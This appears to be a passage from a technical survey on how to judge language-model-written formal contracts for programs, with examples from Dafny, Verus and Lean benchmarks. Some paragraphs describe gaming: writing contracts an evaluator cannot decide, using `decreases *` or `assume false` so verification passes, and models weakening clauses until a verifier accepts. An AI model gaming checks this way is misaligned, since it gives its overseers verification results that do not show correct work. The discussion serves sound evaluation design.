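These drops reflect weak preconditions as well as weak postconditions, because the added tests include both invalid inputs and wrong answers. A contract that admits an invalid input fails Pg ⇒ Pr, which belongs to the completeness direction. The average scores suggest that wrong answers were the bigger problem for Codex, whose contracts rejected 77% of them and 83% of the invalid inputs. Its contracts admitted 91% of the valid inputs. About 9% of them didn't compile, which is enough to explain nearly all of the valid inputs that weren't admitted, so Codex's preconditions can rarely have been too strong.

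Codex could often solve the programming problem even when it got the contract wrong. Among the tasks with a faulty contract, 187 have only one right answer for every input, so the researchers could fairly test Codex's ordinary Python code on them. It solved 153. If the code is right and the contract is too weak, verification succeeds, and nothing prompts anyone to recheck the contract. Asking Codex to review its own contracts would have helped only partly. Of 191 contracts that compiled but failed at least one test, it judged 49 to be correct.

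### Preconditions that exclude valid inputs

A one-character error can make a precondition too strong. In one task from Ye and colleagues, the program must return the k most frequent elements of a list, where k may be at most the number of distinct elements. The reference precondition uses ≤, but o4-mini wrote <, which excludes valid inputs such as the list [5] with k = 1. If all the elements of a list are equal, the generated precondition allows only k = 0.

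Comparing only postconditions would miss an over-strong precondition. A model can copy the reference postcondition word for word and put `requires false` above it. The postconditions then match, and every program passes verification. It's easy to make the mistake of checking only postconditions, because the postcondition describes the result and so seems to contain the whole contract.

A postcondition check guarded by Pg would miss the fault too, since it skips every input the generated precondition excludes. The separate check Pr ⇒ Pg catches the fault.

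Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, often generates over-strong preconditions. It fills in templates to produce many candidate clauses for a Java method, then deletes the ones that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions instead of proving them, so it never refutes one, and contradictory preconditions accumulate. When Misu and colleagues compared Houdini with Daikon and several methods that prompt language models, Houdini had the highest share of verified contracts on both benchmarks, 94.2% and 66.9%. But in 90.7% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid test input.

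Houdini's contracts also show why preconditions and postconditions need separate scores. Of all the verified contracts in the study, 18.9% allowed every right output tested but ruled out fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. Either a weak postcondition or a contradictory precondition can produce this result. With a contradictory precondition, the test for right outputs passes trivially, and the contract is not counted as rejecting any wrong ones. Only the precondition score can distinguish the two faults.

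Language models seem to write over-strong preconditions less often than weak postconditions, at least when the prompt warns against over-strong preconditions. Ye and colleagues told models to make the precondition as permissive as possible. Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, they found a precondition that excluded a valid input in at most 2.3% of attempts, and a postcondition that allowed a wrong output in at most 4.6%. The true rates may be higher, because many attempts didn't compile and the evaluation was inconclusive for others. For example, they found that o4-mini's postcondition allowed a wrong output in 3.1% of attempts, but the evaluation was inconclusive for a further 15.7%.

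### One contract with both faults

Both faults can occur together, as in a contract that a language model wrote for the Java method `changeCase`. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The generated precondition allows only characters from 'A' to 'z' in the standard character order. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase input give some uppercase letter.

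The precondition is too strong because it excludes '+' and '~', which the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak because it accepts 'Q' as the result for 'b' and any character for 'B'. The verifier still accepted the contract. Misu and colleagues point out that repairing it requires weakening the precondition but strengthening the postcondition. Each repair makes the whole contract stronger.

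An overall score helps little in finding these repairs. One existing score is the fraction of slightly changed versions of the method's code that fail verification. For `changeCase`, which had 33 changed versions, the faulty contract scored 0.36 and an exact postcondition scored 0.94, so the score does show that something is missing. But removing the bad precondition raised the score only to 0.39, because the postcondition doesn't cover the characters that the wider precondition allows. Even that gain came from a version that failed because the verifier couldn't prove a range check in the changed code.

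The soundness direction distinguishes over-strong preconditions from weak postconditions. The input '+' refutes Pr ⇒ Pg, so the generated precondition is too strong. The input 'b' with the output 'Q' refutes Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr, so the generated postcondition is too weak. Each counterexample gives the person or model repairing the specification a specific case to fix.

### Mixed cases

A generated contract can also have a precondition that is too strong and a postcondition that is stricter than the reference's. This happens, for example, when it requires the array to be sorted and the result to be the first occurrence of t. Such a contract fails the soundness direction only because of its precondition.

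The opposite mix drops the precondition of array search and allows any i from −1 up to the last index. Neither contract implies the other, because a program that always returns −1 meets this contract but fails the reference, while one that finds t whenever it occurs and returns −5 when it doesn't meets the reference but fails this contract. The soundness direction fails on the postcondition, and the wider precondition doesn't fix that. A score that averaged the two clauses could hide the failure, because the wider precondition would offset the weak postcondition.

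A single postcondition can be both too strong and too weak. In another task from Ye and colleagues, a function returns the smallest of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 that divides n, or 0 if none does. The reference also requires the answer 0 when n = 0. o4-mini overlooked that case, and because every prime divides 0, its contract requires the answer 2. The contract accepts a wrong output and rejects the right one for the same input, so the postcondition check fails in both directions. A correct program would fail verification against this contract, but a program with the same mistake would pass.

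### How often verified contracts were weaker than the reference

*Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for these faults by comparing generated contracts with human-written ones. The generated contracts came from SpecGen, a tool that asks a language model for a contract for existing Java code and revises it using the verifier's error messages. The reference contracts came from a benchmark of 125 Java programs with 173 pairs of preconditions and postconditions, since a contract can have a separate pair for each case of inputs.

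Using GPT-3.5-turbo, SpecGen produced 107 pairs that passed verification. Huang, Sun and colleagues then used the SMT solver Z3 to compare the preconditions and the postconditions separately. Of the 107 pairs, 37 (34.6%) were weaker than the reference, which they call "incomplete", 41 (38.3%) were at least as strong, and 29 (27.1%) were undetermined.

The undetermined group contains both mixed pairs and pairs that Z3 couldn't decide, so 27.1% isn't the rate of mixed contracts. A mixed pair fails the soundness direction whichever clause is weaker. Taken at face value, the results show that between 35% and 62% of the verified pairs failed that direction.

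However, some of the undetermined pairs may be harmless. The search contract that returns −1 for a missing t is stronger than the reference, but its postcondition would appear looser if the postconditions were compared on all inputs. Its precondition is wider, so the pair would look mixed. Huang, Sun and colleagues compare preconditions and postconditions independently, so a contract like this could end up in the undetermined group.

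They also tested newer models and their own method, Path2Spec, which prompts the model to list the execution paths through the code, write a contract for each path, and then merge the contracts. The percentages below are shares of the pairs that passed verification.

| Method and model | Verified pairs | At least as strong as the reference | Weaker | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGen, GPT-3.5-turbo | 107 | 38.3% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
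| SpecGen, GPT-5 | 135 | 57.8% | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| Path2Spec, GPT-3.5-turbo | 132 | 59.1% | 19.7% | 21.2% |
| Path2Spec, GPT-5 | 155 | 73.5% | 5.8% | 20.6% |

Switching SpecGen from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5 more than halved the share of weaker pairs but hardly changed the share of undetermined ones. Describing each path separately, as Path2Spec does, helped with both models, and GPT-3.5-turbo with Path2Spec did about as well as GPT-5 with SpecGen.

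Huang, Sun and colleagues read the weak contracts and found that the model had often merged several branches of the code into one broad statement. One method had three paths, each with its own rule for the result. The generated postcondition only required the result to lie between the smallest and largest values a Java integer can hold, which is true of every integer the method could return. They also blame how such tools respond to failed proofs. On difficult programs, the model tends to weaken or drop clauses until the verifier accepts the rest.

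## Reference implies generated: finding over-constrained and unimplementable specifications

Suppose a model keeps the reference precondition for array search but requires i to be the first position of t. The contract passes the soundness check because the first position of t is a position of t. But for [7, 3, 7] and t = 7, the output 2 satisfies the reference postcondition Qr and not the generated postcondition Qg, so Pr ∧ Qr ⇒ Qg does not hold.

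No wrong program can pass verification against this contract, so the contract passes the soundness check. Its flaw is that it rejects correct programs. Some contracts reject every terminating program, and even these can pass the soundness check.

### Postconditions that forbid right answers

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo et al., 2026) illustrates an overly strong postcondition with a contract of this kind, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for a Dafny method called `LinearSearch`. According to the comment above the method, it should return an index where x occurs, or −1 if there is none. Three of the generated clauses together require exactly that. A fourth also requires that x not occur at any earlier index.

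Dafny accepted the contract. The code scans from the left and stops at the first match, so every run satisfies the fourth clause. The model had the code in its prompt, and the clause closely resembles the loop invariant it wrote for the scan, "no position before i holds x". The model probably described what the code does instead of what the comment asks for.

Faria and colleagues compared the generated contracts for all 110 of their programs with handwritten ones and judged 106 to be logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had a stronger postcondition and three had weaker preconditions, so checking only the soundness direction would have missed all four differences. None had a weaker postcondition, partly because of how the programs were selected. Dafny had to prove each program's test assertions from the contract alone, which filtered out weak postconditions but not the strong one.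 In seven failed attempts that they examined, the code met its contract but the contract was too weak to prove the assertions.

If the reference allows only one output for some input, a generated postcondition that is stricter on that input allows no output. So on a task with one right answer for every input, a generated postcondition that passes the soundness check but fails the completeness check is unimplementable. Of the 581 programming-contest tasks that Agarwal and colleagues collected, 489 have only one right answer per input.

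One of these tasks is to count the points with integer coordinates that lie inside or on at least one of several circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a long postcondition that cuts the circles into horizontal intervals, merges the overlaps and adds up the lengths. For a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and a circle of radius 1 centred at 1, the postcondition rejects the right answer, 13. Agarwal and colleagues list it among the excessively strong postconditions, but it also fails the soundness direction, because it requires the output to equal a number that it computes itself and so accepts a wrong number in place of 13. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the tests on this task with a simpler idea, counting the covered points column by column.

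### Postconditions that allow nothing

A small slip can turn "the first position of t" into a contradiction:

```
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == t
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k <= i ==> a[k] != t
```

The last line should say `k < i`. As written, it also covers k = i, so no output can satisfy the specification: this line requires a[i] to differ from t, while the line above requires a[i] to equal t.

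Qg is now false for every x and y. A false statement implies anything, so Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr holds on every input, and it would still hold if the reference required a position that does *not* contain t. With the reference precondition, the contract passes the whole soundness direction. It fails the completeness direction because, for a = [7] and t = 7, the output 0 satisfies Qr but not Qg.

Checks for vacuous contracts, such as those of Wang and colleagues, don't catch a postcondition that is always false, because that is the opposite fault. Adding a test for always-false postconditions would still miss contradictions that arise only on some inputs. If the same slip occurred in the fourth clause of `LinearSearch`, the contract would still allow −1 when x is absent but would allow no result when x is present.

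### Preconditions that admit too much

An array-search contract that keeps the reference postcondition but drops the precondition is unimplementable. For a = [3] and t = 7, it requires a position in [3] that holds a 7.

Of the four implications, only Pg ⇒ Pr fails, on inputs such as [3] and 7. Pr ⇒ Pg holds because Pg is "true", and the two postcondition checks hold because the postconditions are identical.

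Models do leave out such conditions. In one contest task, the input is n rectangles, some n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point, and the program must find a point that lies in at least n − 1 of them. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that check the coordinates of each rectangle but omit the guarantee. These preconditions admit three rectangles stacked with gaps between them, where no point lies in two, so no program can satisfy a correct postcondition on that input. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the guarantee is the property a proof of correctness would need, so leaving it out would block later verification.

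A second fault can hide that a specification would otherwise be impossible to implement. In the task of choosing four sticks that form a rectangle, Kimi K2.6 left out the guarantee that a rectangle exists, so its precondition allows 100 sticks of all different lengths, which can't form a rectangle. But a program can still meet the contract because the postcondition accepts any two pairs of equal numbers.

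Missing input conditions may be among the more common faults in contracts that pass automatic checks. In *AuXSpec* (2026), two expert reviewers read 100 generated specifications that the automatic evaluation had counted as successes. They found ten errors, all in the conditions for valid inputs and none in the postconditions. Random tests against the reference had missed these errors because random inputs rarely reach the boundary of a missing constraint.

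Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger comparison. Among 3,765 accepted Verus contracts that differed from their reference in at least one check, Verus failed to prove Pg ⇒ Pr for 51.1% and Pr ⇒ Pg for only 16.2%. Some of these proofs may have failed because of the solver's limits rather than a real difference between the contracts.

An over-weak precondition does little harm if the code handles the extra inputs correctly. One of the three over-weak preconditions in Faria and colleagues' study is for `MaxDistEqual`, a method whose description requires a non-empty array. The generated contract omits this requirement, but the code handles an empty array safely and Dafny verified it, so the contract also holds for an input that the description excludes.

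### How an implementable reference protects the generated contract

If the reference is implementable, any generated contract that passes both completeness checks is implementable too. To prove this, assume that for every x with Pr(x) there is some y with Qr(x, y), and that both completeness checks hold. Take any input x that the generated contract admits.

1. Pg(x) holds, and Pg ⇒ Pr, so Pr(x) holds.
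2. The reference is implementable, so some output y satisfies Qr(x, y).
3. Pr(x) and Qr(x, y) hold, and Pr ∧ Qr ⇒ Qg, so Qg(x, y) holds.

The generated contract therefore allows y for x. Since x was any admitted input, the contract is implementable.

Both checks are necessary. The contract without a precondition satisfies Pr ∧ Qr ⇒ Qg but not Pg ⇒ Pr, so the argument fails at step 1. The contract that combines the contradictory postcondition with the reference precondition satisfies Pg ⇒ Pr but not Pr ∧ Qr ⇒ Qg, so the argument fails at step 3.

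Passing the soundness checks does not guarantee that the generated contract is implementable, even when the reference is. The contradictory contract passes both checks against an implementable reference, yet it allows no output. In this direction, implementability carries over from the generated contract to the reference, because any program that meets the generated contract also meets a reference that the contract implies. A verified, terminating program for a generated contract that passes the soundness checks is therefore also evidence that the reference can be met.

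Meyer proves that a specification with a feasible refinement is itself feasible. The theorem applies in both directions, with the reference as the refinement for completeness and the generated contract as the refinement for soundness.

The lemma assumes that the reference is implementable. If it isn't, a generated contract can pass the completeness check and still be unimplementable, and even full equivalence would not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues use 762 references, each with code that Verus has accepted. Ye and colleagues provide a reference program for each of their 189 tasks but a proof for only 46, so the evidence for the other 143 is testing and manual review.

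### Looking for an output directly

Failing the completeness direction doesn't make a contract unimplementable. "The first position of t" fails it, and a left-to-right scan meets the contract. To find unimplementable contracts and nothing else, one can check the definition directly: for every x,

Pg(x) ⇒ there is some y with Qg(x, y)

This check needs no reference, so it also works for tasks where nobody has written one. Dafny already contains the machinery. Its statement `x :| P` assigns to x some value that satisfies P, and, as Koenig and Leino explain, Dafny requires a proof that such a value exists. For array search, the check is one line inside an otherwise empty method:

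```
method HasAnswer(a: array<int>, t: int)
  requires exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == t
{
  var i :| 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == t;
}
```

The precondition states exactly what the assignment needs. Without the `requires` line, the proof must fail, because [3] and 7 is a counterexample.

The proof is harder when finding a solution takes insight. For example, suppose the task is to pair up the integers from l to r so that the two integers in each pair share no divisor above 1. To prove that a solution always exists, a prover has to discover that neighbouring integers never share such a divisor, so it can pair l with l + 1, l + 2 with l + 3, and so on, which also solves the task. If the prover doesn't find this pairing, the check remains undecided.

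The table applies the direct check and the two comparisons to several contracts for array search.

| Generated contract | Soundness direction | Completeness direction | Every admitted input has an allowed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position of t | passes | fails on the postcondition | yes |
| Contradictory postcondition | passes | fails on the postcondition | no |
| No precondition, reference postcondition | passes | fails on the precondition | no |
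| No precondition, −1 if t is absent | passes | fails on the precondition | yes |
| `requires false`, `ensures true` | fails | passes | yes |

The direct check doesn't test whether the contract fits the task. The vacuous contract in the bottom row passes because it admits no inputs. Passing is also necessary but not sufficient for a program that satisfies the contract to exist. For example, a contract could take the text of a program as input and require the output "true" if that program halts and "false" if it doesn't. One of the two answers is always right, so the check passes, but no algorithm can compute the answer in every case.

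### A verified program as a witness

A program that meets the contract settles both points. If the program terminates on every admitted input and its output always satisfies Qg, that output is the y that the direct check requires.

In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and a calculus for the derivation of programs* (1974 manuscript), Dijkstra derives a program for the maximum of x and y. The postcondition requires m to equal x or y and to be at least as large as both. Setting m to x satisfies it if x ≥ y, and setting m to y satisfies it if y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the program always has a correct step available. Dijkstra adds in passing that the derivation also proves that the maximum of two values always exists.

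Ordinary verification catches many over-demanding contracts. Wang and colleagues tested this on accepted Verus programs whose contracts were equivalent to the reference, editing either the precondition or the postcondition and leaving the code unchanged. Verification failed for 729 of 845 candidates meant to weaken the precondition and 691 of 948 meant to strengthen the postcondition. The existing code satisfies the edited contracts that passed, but those that failed aren't necessarily unimplementable, since different code might satisfy them or a better proof might verify the existing code.

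The witness works only if the proof covers termination, because under partial correctness an endless loop satisfies even a contradictory contract. In Dafny, a model can make such a loop verify by adding `decreases *`. Faria and colleagues forbid this as cheating in their prompt for repairing failed proofs. In Verus, the witness also works only if every called function terminates.

An implementation that relies on assumed facts is also an unreliable witness. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and after `assume false` any postcondition follows. Such statements can be legitimate placeholders. Koenig and Leino give an absolute-value method with two assumptions that Dafny cannot yet prove, and later refinements of the module replace them with proved assertions. Until then, Dafny's acceptance of the method doesn't show that its contract can be met.

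A called helper with a contradictory contract and no verified body has the same effect as a contradictory `assume` statement but can be harder to notice, as in the earlier Dafny example of a search method without a body. Misu and colleagues guard against this when they test contracts on concrete cases. For each case, their tool tries to prove that the contract accepts it and, separately, that the contract rejects it. If helpers with their own contracts are involved, a result counts only when exactly one proof succeeds, because two successes would mean that the assumptions contradict each other.

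The documentation of OpenJML, a verifier for Java, describes the general symptom, which is that verification can succeed because no execution can reach the assertions. It recommends checking separately, after a successful proof, that execution can reach the relevant points of the program.

### Miracles and feasibility

Computer scientists worked out the theory of unimplementable specifications long before models wrote any. Dijkstra's 1974 manuscript describes a program by its weakest preconditions. For a program S and a condition R, wp(S, R) holds in exactly those starting states from which S must terminate in a state satisfying R. One of his laws is

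wp(S, false) = false

No state satisfies "false", so no program can be guaranteed to end in a state that does. Dijkstra called this the Law of the Excluded Miracle. The law depends on requiring termination, because under partial correctness an endless loop satisfies {true} C {false}. Dijkstra says he tightened Hoare's approach by requiring the program to finish with the right result.

In *On the Refinement Calculus*, Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) deliberately dropped the law. They added specifications to the programming language as statements. The statement [pre, post] means "starting from a state that satisfies pre, end in a state that satisfies post", and a developer replaces it step by step with code. The language therefore includes [true, false], which must terminate from every starting state in a state that cannot exist. This statement, which they call a miracle, refines every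 program, but no ordinary code can implement it.

To tell the two kinds of specification apart, they call a statement feasible if it obeys Dijkstra's law. They prove that [pre, post] is feasible exactly when pre implies that some final state satisfies post. For a function's contract, this is the direct check above.

Their example shows how a miracle can arise by accident. A programmer wants to set x to 0 and mistakenly decides that the last step will copy y into x. Under the rules of the calculus, the earlier step must then make y equal to 0 while changing only x. The refinement is valid because any step that did this would complete the program correctly, but nobody can write such a step. Morgan and colleagues still find miracles useful during a derivation and compare them to negative numbers, which simplify arithmetic even though one cannot take three things from two.

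They also have a convention that would prevent the missing-precondition fault. If a programmer omits the precondition, the statement means "if it is possible, establish post". In one of their examples, array search, the postcondition "a[i] = v" is enough to derive the precondition "v occurs in a". Under this rule, a model that omitted the precondition would still have written the reference contract. In Dafny, a missing `requires` clause means "true", so the same omission makes the contract unimplementable.

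Under this convention, a contradictory postcondition makes the supplied precondition "false", because no output satisfies the postcondition. The contract is then vacuous, so every program meets it, whereas without the convention none would. The soundness check now catches the fault instead, rejecting the contract because it excludes valid inputs.

Meyer considers and rejects a similar rule, under which the precondition is always the set of inputs that have an acceptable result. Programmers often start from a general relation, such as "the square of the result is approximately the input", and then have to work out that it needs the precondition "the input is at least 0". He keeps the precondition separate from the relation and treats feasibility as something to check. Dafny and Verus contracts work the same way.

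### When a stronger postcondition is a fault

An over-strong postcondition is harmless for a single verified program. `LinearSearch` still returns an index that holds x when the extra clause is also proved. Extra guarantees can even help callers, as in Koenig and Leino's `Max` example.

*ATLAS* builds this tolerance into its pipeline. It fixes a contract before asking a model for the code, but lets the model restate the contract when writing the code. The restated contract must have exactly the original `requires` clauses and at least the original `ensures` clauses. Comparing the text is enough to enforce this, because a list of conditions implies every subset of the list. The program must also verify and pass its tests, so a contradictory addition would normally fail.

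The generated `LinearSearch` contract causes problems when other code has to meet it. Faria and colleagues' programs also include a binary search, whose description likewise allows any index that holds x. For [1, 4, 4, 6] and x = 4, it checks position 2 first and returns 2, although the first 4 is at position 1. If a team used the contract as the standard for all its search methods, the verifier would reject this correct and much faster method. Callers' proofs might by then rely on getting the first position, which could make it even harder to switch to binary search. A benchmark that used the contract to judge submitted programs would also reject correct ones.

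How to interpret the comparison with the reference therefore depends on whether the author left the choice open on purpose. For array search the author did, so requiring "the first position" is a fault in any contract that other programs must meet. In other cases the reference leaves something out by mistake, and the generated contract is better.

Wang and colleagues found that for 1,599 of the 3,765 flagged contracts, Verus proved the soundness direction but not the completeness direction. The accompanying code provably meets any extra requirements in these contracts, so the researchers suggest reviewing the reference as well, particularly when several models add the same requirement. They warn, however, that a stronger contract may still overconstrain the task.

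Their example is `min_array`, the smallest-element function whose repaired reference came up earlier. The original reference didn't require the result to be an element of the array. A comment in the file suggests that someone lost this condition when translating the program from Dafny. Verus accepted 11 generated contracts for the method, from five models. All 11 included the missing condition and therefore failed the completeness direction. When the researchers added the condition to the reference, the original code still verified, and 10 of the 11 contracts were equivalent to the repaired reference.

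## Proving or testing the implications, and what a failure shows

The contracts compared so far were short enough to check by hand, but a benchmark has to compare thousands automatically. Each of the four implications is a claim about every possible input and output. A proof establishes the claim, and a single counterexample refutes it. Often an evaluator finds neither, so its scores depend on how it counts the undecided cases.

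### A proof attempt, then tests

The evaluator that Ye and colleagues built for VERINA tries a proof first and falls back on tests. It treats each implication separately. Suppose the task is again to remove the element at index k from an array s, and the model's precondition is k < s.size − 1, which wrongly excludes the last index. The evaluator checks Pr ⇒ Pg as follows:

1. A language model tries to write a Lean proof that k < s.size implies k < s.size − 1. If Lean accepted one, the evaluator would record that the implication holds. This implication is false, so the attempt fails.
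2. The evaluator turns to the task's test cases. One of them has s = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 4, which is a valid input. Lean computes that 4 < 4 is false, so the generated precondition excludes a valid input and the implication does not hold.
3. Some conditions make a claim about, say, every integer, and Lean can't always compute whether such a claim is true, even with the test values filled in. In that case Plausible, a random tester for Lean, generates 1,000 sets of values for the remaining variables and looks for a violation.
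4. The evaluator runs the same procedure on the negation of the implication. If one of the two runs is inconclusive, it uses the result of the other.

Checking the negation helps with claims that something exists. Random testing can't refute such a claim, because the tester may have missed the right value, but it can refute the negation, which is a claim about every value. Suppose a postcondition expresses "r is even" as "there is a k with r = 2k", and a test case has r = 6. The negation is that no k satisfies 6 = 2k, and the tester refutes it as soon as it tries k = 3.

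The result is "holds" if there is a proof and "does not hold" if there is a counterexample. If the tests pass but there is no proof, the result is "might hold", which counts as a pass. If the tests can't decide either, the result is "unknown". A contract that doesn't compile fails before any proving or testing.

Ye and colleagues had already checked each reference contract against its tests, so the evaluator knows whether Pr and Qr hold for a given case. On a valid input Pr is true, so Pr ⇒ Pg holds exactly when Pg is true. On an invalid input Pr is false, so the implication holds whether or not Pg is true, and the case doesn't test it. By the same reasoning, only one kind of test case can refute each implication.

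| Implication | Fault if it fails | Test case that can show the fault | Example from array search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr ⇒ Pg | precondition too strong | a valid input | [7, 3, 7] and t = 7, if the contract requires a sorted array |
| Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr | postcondition too weak | a valid input with a wrong output | output 1 for [7, 3, 7] and t = 7, if the contract allows any valid index |
| Pg ⇒ Pr | precondition too weak | an invalid input | [3] and t = 7, if the contract has no precondition |
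| Pr ∧ Qr ⇒ Qg | postcondition too strong | a valid input with a right output | output 2 for [7, 3, 7] and t = 7, if the contract requires the first position |

During testing, the evaluator compares the contract with labelled examples and no longer needs the reference. A "might hold" result is only as reliable as those examples. Tasks have a median of 5 valid inputs with correct outputs and 12 cases with an invalid input or a wrong output.

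The choice of examples available to a model while it is writing also matters. Agarwal and colleagues let their agent check its draft against three sample cases, all of which a good contract should accept. A draft with "true" for both conditions passes all three, so this feedback can't reveal that a contract is too weak.

Ye and colleagues asked o4-mini to prove that its own contracts were sound and complete. It succeeded for 3.7% of them, while 51.0% passed testing, including every contract with a proof. The researchers also read 20 randomly chosen contracts that had passed the tests but had no proof, and agreed with the tests each time. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because tests that were wrong one time in ten would still be right on all 20 about 12% of the time.

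Of the ten models tested on VERINA in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, writing a sound and complete contract in 52.3% of attempts. In the later *AuXSpec*, Claude Opus 5 reached 77.8%, and a 27-billion-parameter model trained to write specifications reached 84.5%. When the prompt also included test cases, the trained model's score rose to 91.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 42.1% to 85.1%. VERINA scores are therefore comparable only if the models saw the same information. All these scores are based mainly on agreement with finite sets of tests.

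### Counting the undecided cases

One of o4-mini's contracts, for finding the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, results in an "unknown" because its postcondition makes a claim about every list of integers. Such a claim is a natural way to say that no increasing subsequence is longer, but Lean can't compute whether the claim is true, and Plausible can't usefully sample all lists.

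Ye and colleagues handle such cases by reporting a lower bound, which counts every unknown as a failure, and an upper bound, which counts every unknown as a pass. On the harder part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4's postconditions passed the completeness check in 29.6% of attempts, and the result was unknown in another 29.9%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 29.6% to 59.5%. For GPT-4o mini, only 0.3% of results were unknown, mostly because 90.4% of its postconditions didn't compile.

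Ye and colleagues found that more capable models often write more complicated postconditions, which leads to more unknowns. Counting unknowns as failures therefore tends to understate these models' lead. More random testing only partly solves the problem. Increasing the number of generated values from 10 to 1,000 reduced the share of unknowns by about a third, but increasing it to 2,000 made no further difference.

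Counting unknowns as passes is riskier, because a model can then gain by writing contracts that the evaluator can't decide. Take this postcondition for array search:

*i is a valid index, and either a[i] = t or there are infinitely many primes.*

There are infinitely many primes, so the contract allows any valid index. To show that it accepts the wrong output 1 for [7, 3, 7], an evaluator has to prove that there is a prime above every number, which no finite set of test values can do. A prover with a good library would have this theorem, but the model could write a contract that relies on a harder one. If the evaluator counted "unknown" as a pass, this contract would score as well as an exact one.

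Counting unknowns as failures instead encourages models to write conditions that a computer can evaluate. The drawback is that some properties are clearest as a claim about all lists or all paths, but this scoring doesn't reward obscure contracts. The lower bound is therefore the safer choice for a reward, while a published comparison of models should give both bounds.

An evaluator may also count an undecided case against the contract when the output is right and in its favour when the output is wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, where they test contracts in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A contract qualifies only if a language model proves that it accepts every right output. For each wrong output, the model first judges whether the contract accepts it, and tries to prove acceptance only if the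 answer is yes. The contract passes if the model produces no such proof.

In Yang and colleagues' results for six models, every contract that passed all the right-output tests also passed all the wrong-output tests. They conclude that such contracts are usually precise. A prover too weak to prove that a contract accepts wrong outputs would also produce this pattern. That is less likely here because the prover proved that each of these contracts accepts all the right outputs, an average of 756 per task.

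### Why a failed proof is not a counterexample

Wang and colleagues give each of their four implications, L1 to L4, directly to Verus to prove. An implication is "proved" if Verus proves it, "rejected" if Verus finishes without a proof, and "unresolved" if the attempt doesn't finish, for example because it runs out of time. The first attempt has a limit of 20 seconds, and retries get longer. A rejected implication may still be true, because Verus has only failed to prove it.

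Verus can reject a true implication. Suppose the reference defines the sum of a list by adding the numbers from the front, while the generated contract adds them from the back. The two definitions always agree, but proving this takes induction on the length of the list. Verus doesn't normally find such a proof without help, so it would reject the postcondition checks in both directions.

Yang and colleagues measured how misleading failed proofs can be. They had experts write and review Rocq contracts for the 164 HumanEval problems, then asked language models to prove that each contract accepts the right outputs. The strongest prover they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved the first test case for 75.6% of the contracts but all the test cases for only 30.5%. If every missing proof meant a bad contract, about 70% of the experts' contracts would be bad. Each of these proofs covers a single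 input and output, so it should be much easier than proving an implication about all of them.

Broken test software can cause false alarms too. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) is partly an audit of an older evaluator's results, which listed 469 contracts for VERINA tasks as not passing. For 357 of them, the record contained an error from the test software. The other 112 records didn't contain enough evidence to identify a real fault in the contract.

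Better provers can reduce the number of undecided cases. In *AuXSpec*, each generated contract contains two versions of its postcondition, one that states the requirement and one that Lean can run. AI agents tried to prove the versions equivalent for 501 contracts from the paper's two trained models, and found 497 proofs and 3 counterexamples. The remaining case involved floating-point arithmetic, which Lean proofs can't handle in the same way. The same model had written both versions of each contract to mean the same thing, so this was probably easier than comparing a contract with an independent reference. Even so, for the paper's own dataset, when the model had written the runnable version separately, the median proof was 112 lines long and took an agent about eight minutes.

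### Proofs and tests on the same programs

Wang and colleagues applied both methods to the same programs, so we can see what each one misses. They used 762 tasks, each with a reference program and a reference contract that Verus had accepted. Four existing workflows (AlphaVerus, AutoVerus, StarVerus and VeruSAGE) generated the contracts and proofs, using GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Not every model ran in every workflow, but each combination ran with and without worked examples in the prompt, which gave 13,716 programs. Several of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates below are better evidence about the evaluation methods than about what current models can do.

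Verus accepted 7,134 of the programs. The researchers removed 53 that lacked the function the task asked for, then checked the other 7,081 for vacuity, on test cases and against the reference, as described earlier. The test suites contained 4,716 right outputs, 4,028 wrong outputs and 2,897 invalid inputs.

All three checks passed for 42.3%, and at least one failed for 53.5%. The remaining 4.2% had no failures but at least one incomplete check. Counting them as passes would raise the pass rate to 46.5%.

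The 42.3% pass rate is best read as a lower bound. Of the 3,790 programs that failed a check, 55.0% failed only because Verus rejected an implication, and 44.7% had a concrete counterexample or a provably vacuous contract. If all the programs without such evidence had good contracts, the pass rate would be about 76%. That upper bound is generous because the tests can't detect some real differences.

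Programs that Verus accepted were more likely to have good contracts. Verus proved the contract equivalent to the reference for 46.8% of accepted programs, but for only 14.5% of those that compiled and failed verification. Acceptance rates were still a poor way to compare systems. With Qwen3-Coder, StarVerus's acceptance rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than VeruSAGE's, yet their rates of sound, complete and equivalent contracts differed by at most half a point. Within StarVerus, DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's, again with no clear difference in those contract rates. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved both acceptance and most measures of quality, although much of the improvement on the test cases came from more programs passing Verus's type checks.

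The test cases caught 23.6% of the accepted programs. Of these 1,672 programs, 1,666 had also failed the comparison with the reference, so the tests rarely found a problem that the comparison had missed. The tests were useful mainly because they usually supplied a counterexample, which a rejected implication lacks.

Passing the tests was weak evidence of equivalence. Of the 4,749 programs that passed every available test case, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The share ranged from 51.0% to 70.5% across the combinations of workflow, model and prompt. Some of the other contracts may be equivalent too, since a missing proof doesn't show a difference. To find out what the tests miss, the researchers needed contracts with known differences from the reference.

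### The stronger postconditions that no test caught

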